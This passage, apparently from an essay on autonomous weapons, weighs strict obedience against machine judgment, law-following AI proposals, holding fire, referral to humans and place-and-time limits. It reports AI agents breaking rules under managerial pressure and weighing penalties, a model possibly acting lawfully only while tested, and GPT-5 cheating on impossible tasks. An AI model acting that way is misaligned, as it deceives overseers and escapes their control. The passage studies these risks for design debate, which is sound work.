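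A ruler who replaces his guards with automated guns so that no one can refuse his orders also loses the people who would have corrected his mistakes. Suppose he orders the guns to stop every vehicle at the palace gate during a riot, and then has a heart attack. The guns would fire at the ambulance, which human guards would have let in.

This link between correction and refusal is strong for people and for machines with fixed rules, but it may be weaker for AI models. A company could try to train a model that recognises the ambulance but never questions an order to shoot protesters. The ruler would have to let the model interpret his orders, and he could not rule out that it would decide he did not really mean the order to shoot. But he might prefer that risk to the risk that a general like Xu would refuse.

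### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

One response is to design AI agents to refuse illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer-based work as competently as human experts, should obey the law whatever the people directing them want. The law would give these agents duties without treating them as persons with rights. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) apply the idea to governments. They argue that before a government gives agents power, it should verify that the agents will obey the law "even when instructed not to".

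Soldiers already have a similar duty. American military law requires them to obey lawful orders, but does not excuse them for obeying an order that any ordinary person would know to be illegal. If drones had the same duty, they would refuse a ruler's order to fire on a peaceful crowd, even if no human soldier was involved.

The law itself can be unjust. East German law allowed border guards to shoot at people who tried to escape, and after reunification German courts convicted some guards anyway, holding that such killings violated basic justice. A machine that followed East German law would not have opened the gate at Bornholmer Strasse. A government that wants obedient weapons can also first change the law to permit what it wants them to do.

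The law often protects people through standards such as proportionality. A law-following weapon could refuse to bomb a hospital full of patients, but it would have much more difficulty judging an attack that might kill 15 civilians for a large military gain. An army would not use a weapon that refused every doubtful order, yet a weapon that refused only flagrantly illegal orders would let most specification errors pass. For example, an order to shoot anyone who crosses a line might not look illegal until a child crosses it.

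Evidence also suggests that telling a model to obey a rule isn't enough. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models as purchasing assistants for companies. Financial incentives, demands from managers, pressure from employees and news of what others had got away with each led to large failures to comply. Stating the penalty for a violation could make compliance worse, because it let a model calculate that breaking the law was worth the penalty. Benchmark scores did not predict which models would comply. In military use, a hurried commander could put pressure on a model much as those managers did.

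*The Law-Following AI Framework* also raises the worry that a system might appear to follow the law during tests and stop when oversight weakens. Whoever trains the model decides how it interprets the law. An army may reasonably object to a company's lawyers influencing every decision to fire, but citizens may object if the army trains the model that judges whether its own actions are legal.

The proposal's supporters consider it unfinished. O'Keefe and colleagues called their article "only a first step", and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe such systems as "plausibly desirable". The idea is most convincing for flagrant crimes, where refusal would be easy to justify and there might no longer be a human soldier present to refuse.

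### Freedom only to hold fire

A designer can avoid much of the risk of judgment by letting the system use it to hold fire when its rule requires it to shoot, but never to shoot at anyone the rule protects.

Suppose a system with full discretion wrongly spares an attacker in 0.9% of situations and wrongly shoots a protected person in 0.1%. If sparing an attacker does 1 unit of harm and shooting a protected person does 100, the first mistake causes an average of 0.009 units of harm per situation and the second causes 0.1. Forbidding the system to depart from its instructions in order to shoot would remove more than 90% of the harm from its wrong departures. These numbers are made up, but the result will be similar wherever wrongly shooting someone is much worse than wrongly sparing someone.

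One-way discretion, meaning the freedom only to hold fire, would have let the gun spare the child and a robot spare Scharre's goatherd. It would not have saved the jets near the Gettysburg, because the captain already had that freedom and saw no reason to use it.

The drawback is that some attackers get through, probably more of them over time, because raiders who learn that the gun holds fire for a child with a ball may send one. Holding fire can also be the more harmful choice, since a gun guarding a hospital may have to shoot to protect the patients. Against incoming rockets, one wrong decision to hold fire could kill everyone in a barracks. One-way discretion also cannot fix a rule that is too narrow, such as one that protects anyone in a medic's uniform, including a raider who stole it.

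### Stopping to ask

A system can also refer a case to a person when it has doubts. Let $A$ be the cost of asking, including the delay. If the person will answer correctly, asking makes sense when

$$A < \min\{\,pL,\;(1-p)K\,\}$$

where $p$ is again the probability that the rule is wrong. The right-hand side is the expected harm if the system makes the better choice without help. With $L$ at 100, $K$ at 10 and a 2% chance that the rule is wrong, following the rule has an expected harm of 2 and departing from it 9.8. The system should then ask if that costs less than 2.

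Asking a human has worked well in some tests. In one, GPT-5 cheated on far fewer impossible tasks once it could call a human. But the system must first notice a reason to doubt. For example, a gun that checked only whether its target was a person would not have asked about the child.

Every question also takes somebody's time. Twelve guns that each observe 230 people a day have 2,760 encounters in total. If they ask about 5% of these and each answer takes two minutes, answering takes more than four and a half hours a day. That is manageable if the questions are spread evenly over the day, but during an attack they would come all at once.

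An enemy can also jam the radio, so somebody must decide beforehand what the system does when it gets no answer. Jamming disarms a system that is set to hold fire, whereas a system set to fire will do so without human approval.

### Narrow limits of place and time

The commander could instead keep the weapon strictly obedient and use it only where its rule is very unlikely to be wrong. The Red Cross proposal includes limits of this kind. At the fuel base, the gun might cover only the ground inside a locked inner fence, and only between two and four in the morning, when no villager, farmer or patrol has any reason to be there.

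In the model, these limits lower $g$. If the rule is wrong only once in 100,000 situations, strict obedience does less harm than judgment, even with guards behind the gun, as the last row of the table shows. Limits also reduce the number of encounters, so a rule that turns out much worse than expected has fewer chances to kill. They make testing easier too, because fewer kinds of scene can occur within them.

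These limits make the weapon much less useful. The base still needs guards for the other 22 hours and for everything outside the inner fence, and raiders who discover the schedule can attack when the gun is off. A city street or a village under attack may have no place or time in which a simple rule is safe. The limits also need upkeep, like the labels in a target database. If a storm knocks down part of the fence, villagers can wander into the gun's area while its map still marks that area as closed to civilians.
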